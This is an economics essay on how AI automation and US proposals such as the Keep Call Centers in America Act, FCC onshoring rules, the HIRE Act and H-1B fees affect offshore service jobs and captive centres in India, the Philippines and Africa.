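The developer in Lagos pays for his own electricity and internet, but a multinational that opens an office there pays for the generator and the connection, and usually trains the people it hires. This is one reason poorer countries compete for such offices. AI could make companies less interested in opening them, and so could several measures that American politicians have proposed since the summer of 2025.

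### What a country gains from a foreign office

A captive centre sells its work to its own parent company, and the parent's payments count as exports. The centre usually charges what it costs to run plus a margin, because the local tax authority wants some profit to tax. Suppose a centre costs $100 million a year to run and charges its parent $115 million. At a tax rate of 25%, the government collects less than $4 million on the profit. The country gains much more from the $100 million, which goes mostly to staff, landlords and suppliers, and from the income tax that the staff pay. (These figures are invented.)

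Staff also take what they learn with them when they leave. A clerk who has settled claims for an American insurer for five years knows how the business works, and can go on to supervise others, redesign the process or start a firm. India's IT industry grew in roughly this way, from cheap maintenance of other companies' code to research and design. But a foreign office competes for engineers with local firms, some of which can't match its pay.

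### Whether services can replace factories

Most countries that grew rich did so by moving farm workers into factories. Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, argues that factories could employ people with little schooling and sell to the whole world, and that their productivity tended to catch up with that of richer countries even in badly governed countries. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), he showed that factory employment now peaks earlier in a country's development, and at lower incomes, than it used to. He doubts that services can take over this role, because software firms, which can export, mostly hire graduates, while the shops and hair salons that employ people with little schooling can sell only to local customers with limited money to spend.

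Baldwin and Rikard Forslid took the opposite view in *Globotics and Development* (2020). They expected robots to leave factories with few jobs, while digital technology would let people sell many more kinds of services abroad. Growth through services, as in India, might then become the norm. Raghuram Rajan and Rohit Lamba made a similar case for India in *Breaking the Mould* (2023).

Much of the dispute is about how many jobs exported services can create. India's captive centres have added about 130,000 staff a year since 2021. The Indian government has estimated that the country needs nearly eight million new jobs outside farming every year, so the centres supply less than 2% of them. On numbers alone, Rodrik has the better argument. That share leaves out the cooks, drivers and builders whom well-paid engineers employ, but even if each new job in a centre supported four others, the total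 would be less than a tenth of what India needs.

If AI lets people with less schooling do skilled work for foreign clients, as Frey expects, exported services could employ more of them. But if it takes over phone support and data entry first, the remaining jobs in exported services will require even more education than they do now. The fall in Indian job listings for people with only secondary schooling points towards the second outcome.

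### How AI could change where companies invest

A company choosing a country for a support office weighs wages against other costs and risks. If wages make up 70% of the cost of running the office, choosing a country where they are 75% lower cuts the total by about half. If AI does most of the work and wages shrink to 20% of the cost, the saving is only 15%. A bad power supply or a dispute over customer data could easily cancel that saving.

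An operation that consists mostly of AI agents depends more on computing power, which needs cheap and reliable electricity, and the company may have to keep customers' data in a particular country. Rich countries have an advantage in most of these, which is why Ide and Talamàs put all the compute in the rich region of their model. But an agent doesn't have to run in the country where its human supervisors work, so a company could still put the supervisors in Manila.

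*How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South’s IT Services Sector*, published in 2024 by the American technology think tank ITIF, argued that the IT services poorer countries export most are also among the easiest to automate. It warned that rich countries might automate this work or bring it home. Two years later, demand for the most easily automated work has weakened, but the captive centres have kept growing.

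### Captive centres in India

India had 2,117 captive centres in the year to March 2026, according to Nasscom and Zinnov's *The GCC Value Orbit* (2026). Nasscom is the Indian technology industry's association, and Zinnov is a consultancy that advises companies on such centres, so both benefit from good news about them. The figures for five years earlier come from International Business Times India's *Nasscom Warns H-1B Fee Hike Could Impact US Innovation, Jobs*. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

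| | Year to March 2021 | Year to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres | about 1,600 | 2,117 | +32% |
| Staff | 1.7 million | 2.36 million | +39% |
| Revenue | $61.4 billion | $98.4 billion | +60% |
| Revenue per worker | $36,100 | $41,700 | +15% |

Headlines about the report noted that revenue had almost reached the $100 billion that Nasscom forecast in 2024 for 2030. Agarwal (2026), in *The big boom*, called the pace far ahead of expectations. Part of this apparent speed is probably due to a change in counting. In 2024 Nasscom and Zinnov put revenue for the year to March 2024 at $64.6 billion, but the new figures imply about $81 billion for that year if revenue grew steadily between the two dates in the table. Growth in the new figures is still substantial, at about 10% a year.

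A centre charges its parent its running costs plus a margin, so revenue per worker mostly measures what a worker costs. It rose by 15% in five years, less than American prices did. If the centres had moved quickly from simple work to research and design, the cost of the average worker should have risen much more. The rupee fell against the dollar over the same period, which hides some of the increase in pay.

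Nasscom and Zinnov sort the centres into four levels. At the lowest, 13% of centres exist mainly to save money and have little control over what they do. Another 43% are building up skills and reliable delivery, 39% are responsible for a whole product or function, and 5% lead part of the parent's business. Nasscom and Zinnov think about three-quarters could reach the top two levels by 2030, up from 44% now. The Free Press Journal's *India's GCC industry records $98.4 billion revenue in FY26* adds that complex problem-solving makes up 38.1% of the centres' work and that advanced research has doubled since 2015. These figures depend on how the centres and their advisers describe the work. The percentages for the four levels also count centres, not people, so a support centre with 10,000 staff counts the same as a design office with 50.

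One line in the report suggests that hiring may slow. Nasscom and Zinnov write that "redeployment is replacing recruitment", meaning that centres retrain existing staff for new tasks instead of hiring more people.

### New work, or the same work under a new employer

Suppose an American bank pays an Indian IT firm for the work of 500 engineers. It then opens its own "captive" centre in Hyderabad, hires 450 of them and ends the contract. The number of captive-centre staff in India rises by 450, but India has lost 50 jobs and no work has moved from America. If much of the growth in captive centres happened this way, it would be weak evidence that skilled work is moving to cheaper countries.

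Demand for IT staff in India rose 16% in 2025 to 1.8 million roles, and captive centres' share of that demand rose from about 15% to about 27%, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI cuts routine IT jobs as GCCs drive 2026 hiring in India*, which relays a report in The Hans India.

| Roles that employers wanted to fill | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Captive centres | about 230,000 | about 490,000 |
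| All other employers | about 1.32 million | about 1.31 million |
| Total | about 1.55 million | 1.8 million |

By this calculation, captive centres accounted for all of the growth, while demand from everyone else stayed level. If the centres had only taken over existing work, demand elsewhere should have fallen by about as much as theirs rose. But the doubling in the first row looks doubtful, because the same article reports that job opportunities at captive centres rose by 7%, and quotes the staffing firm Xpheno saying that technology hiring was sluggish throughout December 2025. The figures may cover different periods, or one of them may be wrong.

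The five large IT firms have also been slowly adding staff since their 2025 layoffs. Together, the figures suggest that India's total has grown and that captive centres have taken some work from outsourcing firms. The centres are the strongest evidence that AI has not ended skilled offshoring.

They are weaker evidence that jobs are leaving richer countries, because a company can double its staff in Bengaluru while its American staff also grows. To settle this, someone would have to check what happened to similar jobs in the parent companies' home offices, but multinationals seldom publish staff numbers in that detail.

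### Investment figures for 2025

Official statistics on foreign direct investment (FDI), the money that companies put into operations or firms they control abroad, are poor at showing any of this. *World Investment Report 2026*, from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, puts the world total for 2025 at $1.6 trillion, up 6%. Flows to developed economies rose by 11% and flows to developing ones by 2%. Flows to lower-middle-income countries, which include India and the Philippines, fell by 5%.

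Foreign investment in India rose from $27 billion to $39 billion, while investment in the other lower-middle-income countries fell 16%, from about $120 billion to $101 billion. Much of that fall is probably due to Egypt, which had an enormous one-off property deal in 2024 and dropped out of the world's top 20 recipients in 2025. The fall is therefore very weak evidence about call centres.

Trade Treasury Payments' *A stark contrast in FDI investment in high-income vs low-income countries* reports that UNCTAD's early estimate put India's inflow at $47 billion and attributed the rise mainly to services, including finance, IT and research, as well as manufacturing. The later figure is $8 billion lower. The early estimate of growth in developed economies was revised even more, from 43% to 11%. Because the revisions can be this large, arguments about AI are better based on the later figures.

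Announcements of new projects better show what companies plan to build. Their total value barely changed in 2025, but it rose 19% in developed economies and fell 18% in developing ones. Data centres drove most of the growth. According to eTrade for all, UNCTAD's early estimate of announced investment in them was more than $270 billion, over a fifth of the value of all new projects, and France, the United States and South Korea were among the main hosts. Investment is moving towards places with capital and power, as expected from the argument about AI.

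This doesn't mean that the data centres replaced offices in poorer countries. An office mainly needs desks and laptops, so even a large one adds little to investment totals, while one data centre can cost billions and employ a few hundred people. India's captive centres earned about two and a half times as much in a year as the country received in foreign investment. A country could lose half its call centres without a visible change in its FDI figures.

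### Outsourcing contracts in 2025 and 2026

ISG, an American advisory firm, counts commercial outsourcing contracts with an annual value of at least $5 million. Its managed services category, in which a supplier runs a function such as payroll or IT support for several years, is the closest to the work of TCS or a Philippine call-centre company.

In the first nine months of 2025, business process contracts fell by 22% and engineering contracts rose by 36%, according to *3Q25 ISG Index Recap* (Jones and Hall, 2025). This fits the expected effect of AI, since routine office work is easier to automate than engineering, but the pattern did not last. *1Q26 ISG Index Recap* (Jones and Hall, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, large cost-cutting deals supported business process work, while applications and engineering were weaker because clients were spending less on optional projects.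 A few very large contracts can change a single quarter's results, so neither pattern is strong evidence on its own.

Jones (2026) reports in *1H26 ISG Index Recap* that managed services grew by only 2.7% in the first half of 2026. Spending on rented cloud infrastructure grew by 66%. Clients were giving more work to fewer suppliers, in larger and longer deals meant to save money. Longer deals give outsourcing firms some security but also postpone the renewals that would reveal a drop in demand.

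Contracts and captive centres should be considered together, because a bank that moves work from a supplier to its own centre in India lowers ISG's total without taking any work out of the country. ISG's figures also include work that suppliers do in the client's own country.

### What American politicians have proposed

In early December 2026, none of the measures below was restricting offshore work, but two had already taken up companies' time and cost them legal fees.

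| Measure | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Loss of federal grants for companies that move call centres abroad | In committee in both houses of Congress |
| FCC onshoring rules | A limit on the share of calls that telecoms companies handle abroad | Proposed in March 2026, comments received |
| HIRE Act | A 25% tax on payments for foreign services | In the Senate Finance Committee |
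| $100,000 H-1B fee | A charge for hiring skilled workers from abroad | Blocked by a court, with an appeal under way |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | A similar charge that covers more applicants | Proposed in August 2026, comments received |

Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and James Justice, a Republican, introduced the call-centre bill on 29 July 2025, according to GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), and House supporters followed in August. A company would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call-centre work abroad, and would then be put on a public list. The rule would apply to companies that send at least 30% of their call volume overseas, according to PolicySoup's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, which still listed the bill in committee in June 2026.

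Companies on the list could not get new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years, according to *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), from Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Those that already had a grant would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the money received, or nearly all of it over a year. A company that takes no federal money would face little more than bad publicity.

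A second part of the bill covers almost every company with customer service. At the start of a call, agents would have to say where they are, and customers could ask for someone in the United States. A company using AI would have to disclose that the customer is talking to a machine and, on request, transfer the call to someone in the United States. A firm that replaced its Manila call centre with AI agents would avoid the public list, but would still need staff in the United States to take the transferred calls.

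The proposals of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, do not need a vote in Congress. They would apply to phone, mobile, cable and satellite television companies, and to the internet service these companies sell. The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) proposes to cap the share of calls handled abroad and asks whether the limit should be 30%. Agents abroad would have to be proficient in American Standard English, and customers would have the right to know where the agent is and to have the call transferred to the United States. The FCC (2026) gives poor service, scams, the safety of customers' data and jobs as its reasons.

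An English test could even help the Philippines, because Filipino agents would probably pass it more easily than most competitors, but the cap would hurt the country. Telecoms groups told the FCC in June that it has no legal authority to impose the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026). A court may have to decide whether they are right. The wireless industry, which opposes the rules, estimates that they would cost it more than $6.3 billion at first and at least $1.8 billion a year afterwards, The National Law Review reports.

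Roughly half of the Philippine industry's revenue comes from work that doesn't involve phone calls, such as software, digital marketing and content moderation. The FCC's draft rules would not apply to most of this work, although the agency has asked whether to extend them to emails, texts and chats.

### The tax on outsourcing payments

The HIRE Act is the harshest measure and currently the least likely to pass. On 16 September 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, tried to get it through the Senate without a formal vote, but Democrats blocked him, according to his office's *Moreno Bill to Crackdown on Foreign Outsourcing Blocked by Senate Democrats* (2025). A version dated 6 October went to the Finance Committee (U.S. Senate, *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act*, 2025). Some months later, the accounting firm EisnerAmper noted that the bill had no cosponsor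 or House counterpart and called it mainly a political message.

The proposed HIRE Act would put a 25% tax on payments to foreign persons for work that directly or indirectly benefits American consumers, and would stop companies deducting those payments from their taxable profit. In *HIRE Act Would Impose Excise Tax on Outsourcing Payments*, the accounting firm BDO expects the bill to affect call centres and shared service centres, which do back-office work for a whole company.

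The loss of the deduction matters nearly as much as the tax. In the invented example from the cost rule, a unit of work costs $60 at home and $50 abroad. The next table adds the 21% US corporate tax rate, assuming that the whole $50 goes to a foreign supplier and that the company can't deduct the new tax either.

| | At home | Abroad today | Abroad under the HIRE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a unit | $60 | $50 | $50 |
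| Outsourcing tax | $0 | $0 | $12.50 |
| Saved by deducting the cost | −$12.60 | −$10.50 | $0 |
| Final cost | $47.40 | $39.50 | $62.50 |

Hiring abroad would go from 17% cheaper to 32% more expensive. The foreign supplier would have to cut its price to about $38 a unit to compete.

The tax would not apply to AI agents that run in the United States. With an agent and a human checker, a unit in the example costs $13 at home and $11.33 abroad. A 25% tax on the foreign checker's $8.33 raises the cost abroad to about $13.40, before counting the lost deduction. The law would therefore encourage companies to use agents and to move the remaining human work home.

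### The H-1B fee

The H-1B visa lets American employers bring in foreign workers with a degree and specialist knowledge, and technology companies use it most. Congress limits new visas under the main programme to 85,000 a year. In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee on many applications for workers outside the United States.

A federal court in Massachusetts ruled the $100,000 H-1B visa fee unlawful on 8 June 2026, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to let the government collect it during the appeal. JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reports that the judges thought the government unlikely to win. According to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2026), Trump has since extended the order to September 2027, but the extension has no effect while the ruling stands. Lawyers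 expect the appeal to continue into 2027, the same source says.

The government is meanwhile trying again by a slower route that may hold up better in court. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a charge of $103,265 on every application under the annual limit, including those for foreign graduates already in the country. The public could comment until 24 September. Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) reports that the government expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year. Raising that much would take about 85,000 visas, so the estimate is right only if employers still want every one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told the government that the fee could leave some visas unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed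 rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026).

This measure works against the others because it makes bringing an engineer to America more expensive, and so makes employing her in India more attractive. Spread over the six years a visa can last, the fee comes to about $8.60 an hour. Adding that to the $60 cost of the home worker in the example nearly doubles the saving from hiring abroad, from $10 to $18.60 a unit.

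In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), Britta Glennon found that multinationals responded to an earlier tightening of the visa programme by employing more people abroad, especially in India, China and Canada. They added roughly 0.4 jobs abroad for each visa they were refused. If the new fee stopped all 85,000 visas, which is very unlikely, the same rate would create about 34,000 jobs abroad, around a quarter of what India's captive centres add in an average year. Any real effect would be smaller and spread over several countries, so the fee can explain at most a small part of the centres' growth. Most of that growth also happened before September 2025.

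### How a proposal delays investment

A proposed law can cost a company money even if it never passes, because the company may delay a decision until it knows the outcome. Suppose a company can spend $10 million, which it can't recover, to open a centre abroad and save $5 million a year for the next five years. Congress will vote within a year on a bill that would wipe out the savings. The company can open the centre now, or wait for the vote and, if the bill fails, save for only four years.

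| Chance that the law passes | Expected gain from opening now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15 million | $10 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $8 million |
| 40% | $5 million | $6 million |
| 60% | $0 | $4 million |

Once the chance of a restriction passes one in three, waiting is better, even though opening now would still make money on average. The HIRE Act is probably far below that threshold, but the FCC's rules might be above it for a phone company. Bills also lapse when a Congress ends, and the present one ends in early January 2027, so the call-centre bill and the HIRE Act will need new sponsors and new bill numbers. The lapse could reassure companies or just make them wait longer.

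Ralf Ellspermann of the outsourcing adviser PITON-Global says that large American companies have put Philippine expansions on hold because of political risk. He gives no names or numbers, and his firm makes its money from companies worried about where to outsource. Punongbayan, in The Straits Times, considers such a delay plausible and wants economists to study it separately from automation. Concentrix has nonetheless announced its new site in Quezon City.

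The effects of AI and of US proposals to restrict offshoring are difficult to separate because both affect the same jobs. A difference-in-differences study that compares call-centre agents with machine operators after July 2025 would attribute the damage from both to AI. The World Bank's estimates for South Asia avoid this problem because they use job listings that end in early 2025, but studies that use later data will face it.

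Some comparisons could help separate the effects of the US proposals from those of AI. Back-office work such as data entry is highly exposed to AI, but the call-centre bill hardly affects it. The FCC's rules would cover Verizon's calls but not a bank's. British and Australian clients have access to the same AI as American ones but don't face the threat of these laws. If Philippine hiring slowed equally for clients in all three countries, AI or weak demand would be a likelier cause than the US proposals.

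Even these comparisons would miss cases where the politics of offshoring leads companies to automate. AnswerConnect, a company that answers calls for other businesses, warned the FCC that its rules would speed up the use of AI in customer service, according to Outsource Accelerator. It cited a survey of 6,000 adults in which 83% preferred to speak to a person. A phone company that may no longer use call centers in Manila and can't find enough staff in Ohio could use AI instead.

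### What governments are doing in response

India has mostly tried to make captive centres cheaper and simpler to run. The tax authority has to check that a centre charges its parent a fair price, and disputes over this can last years. Nasscom and Zinnov report that India has widened its safe-harbour scheme, under which the authority accepts a fixed profit margin without dispute, and has promised faster advance agreements on prices. State governments offer subsidies for buildings, rent, electricity, research and training.

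No one has measured how many centres these policies attracted. The tax changes are too recent to explain growth up to March 2026, and the state subsidies may partly move centres between Indian states. Subsidies for electricity or training do, however, lower costs that should matter more as wages become less important.

The Philippines has concentrated on diplomacy. Its ambassador in Washington, Jose Manuel Romualdez, has asked American lawmakers to exempt the country from the call-centre bill and has urged American companies to lobby for softer rules, according to Outsource Accelerator. Outsource Accelerator's *Philippines moves to protect IT-BPM jobs from U.S. reshoring* reports that Senator Risa Hontiveros introduced a resolution calling for a national strategy against protectionism in services. Panay News' *Gov’t ready to aid BPO sector vs US protectionist policies* reports that the government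 also hopes a wider range of customers and services will limit the damage. The bill is still in committee, so no exemption can be granted yet, and an exemption would not protect jobs from AI.

Training is the usual response to AI, but Punongbayan asks, "upskill into what?" He wants the government and the industry association to work out which jobs trainees can realistically get, and to judge programmes by whether people find work, keep it and earn more. So far, most of the evidence shows only that programmes exist. In 2024 ITIF similarly worried that governments were moving quickly to retrain people but not on a scale that matched the risk.

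African governments are still trying to attract the industry. South Africa pays companies a grant for new jobs that serve foreign customers, on condition that most go to young people, and Egypt subsidises training and recruits foreign firms through a state agency. These schemes reward hiring, which suits a country with high youth unemployment. They also commit public money to phone and back-office work when American companies have two new reasons to hesitate before sending it abroad. A grant paid per job is less risky for the government than building an office park that may not find tenants, because the grant costs nothing if the jobs never arrive.
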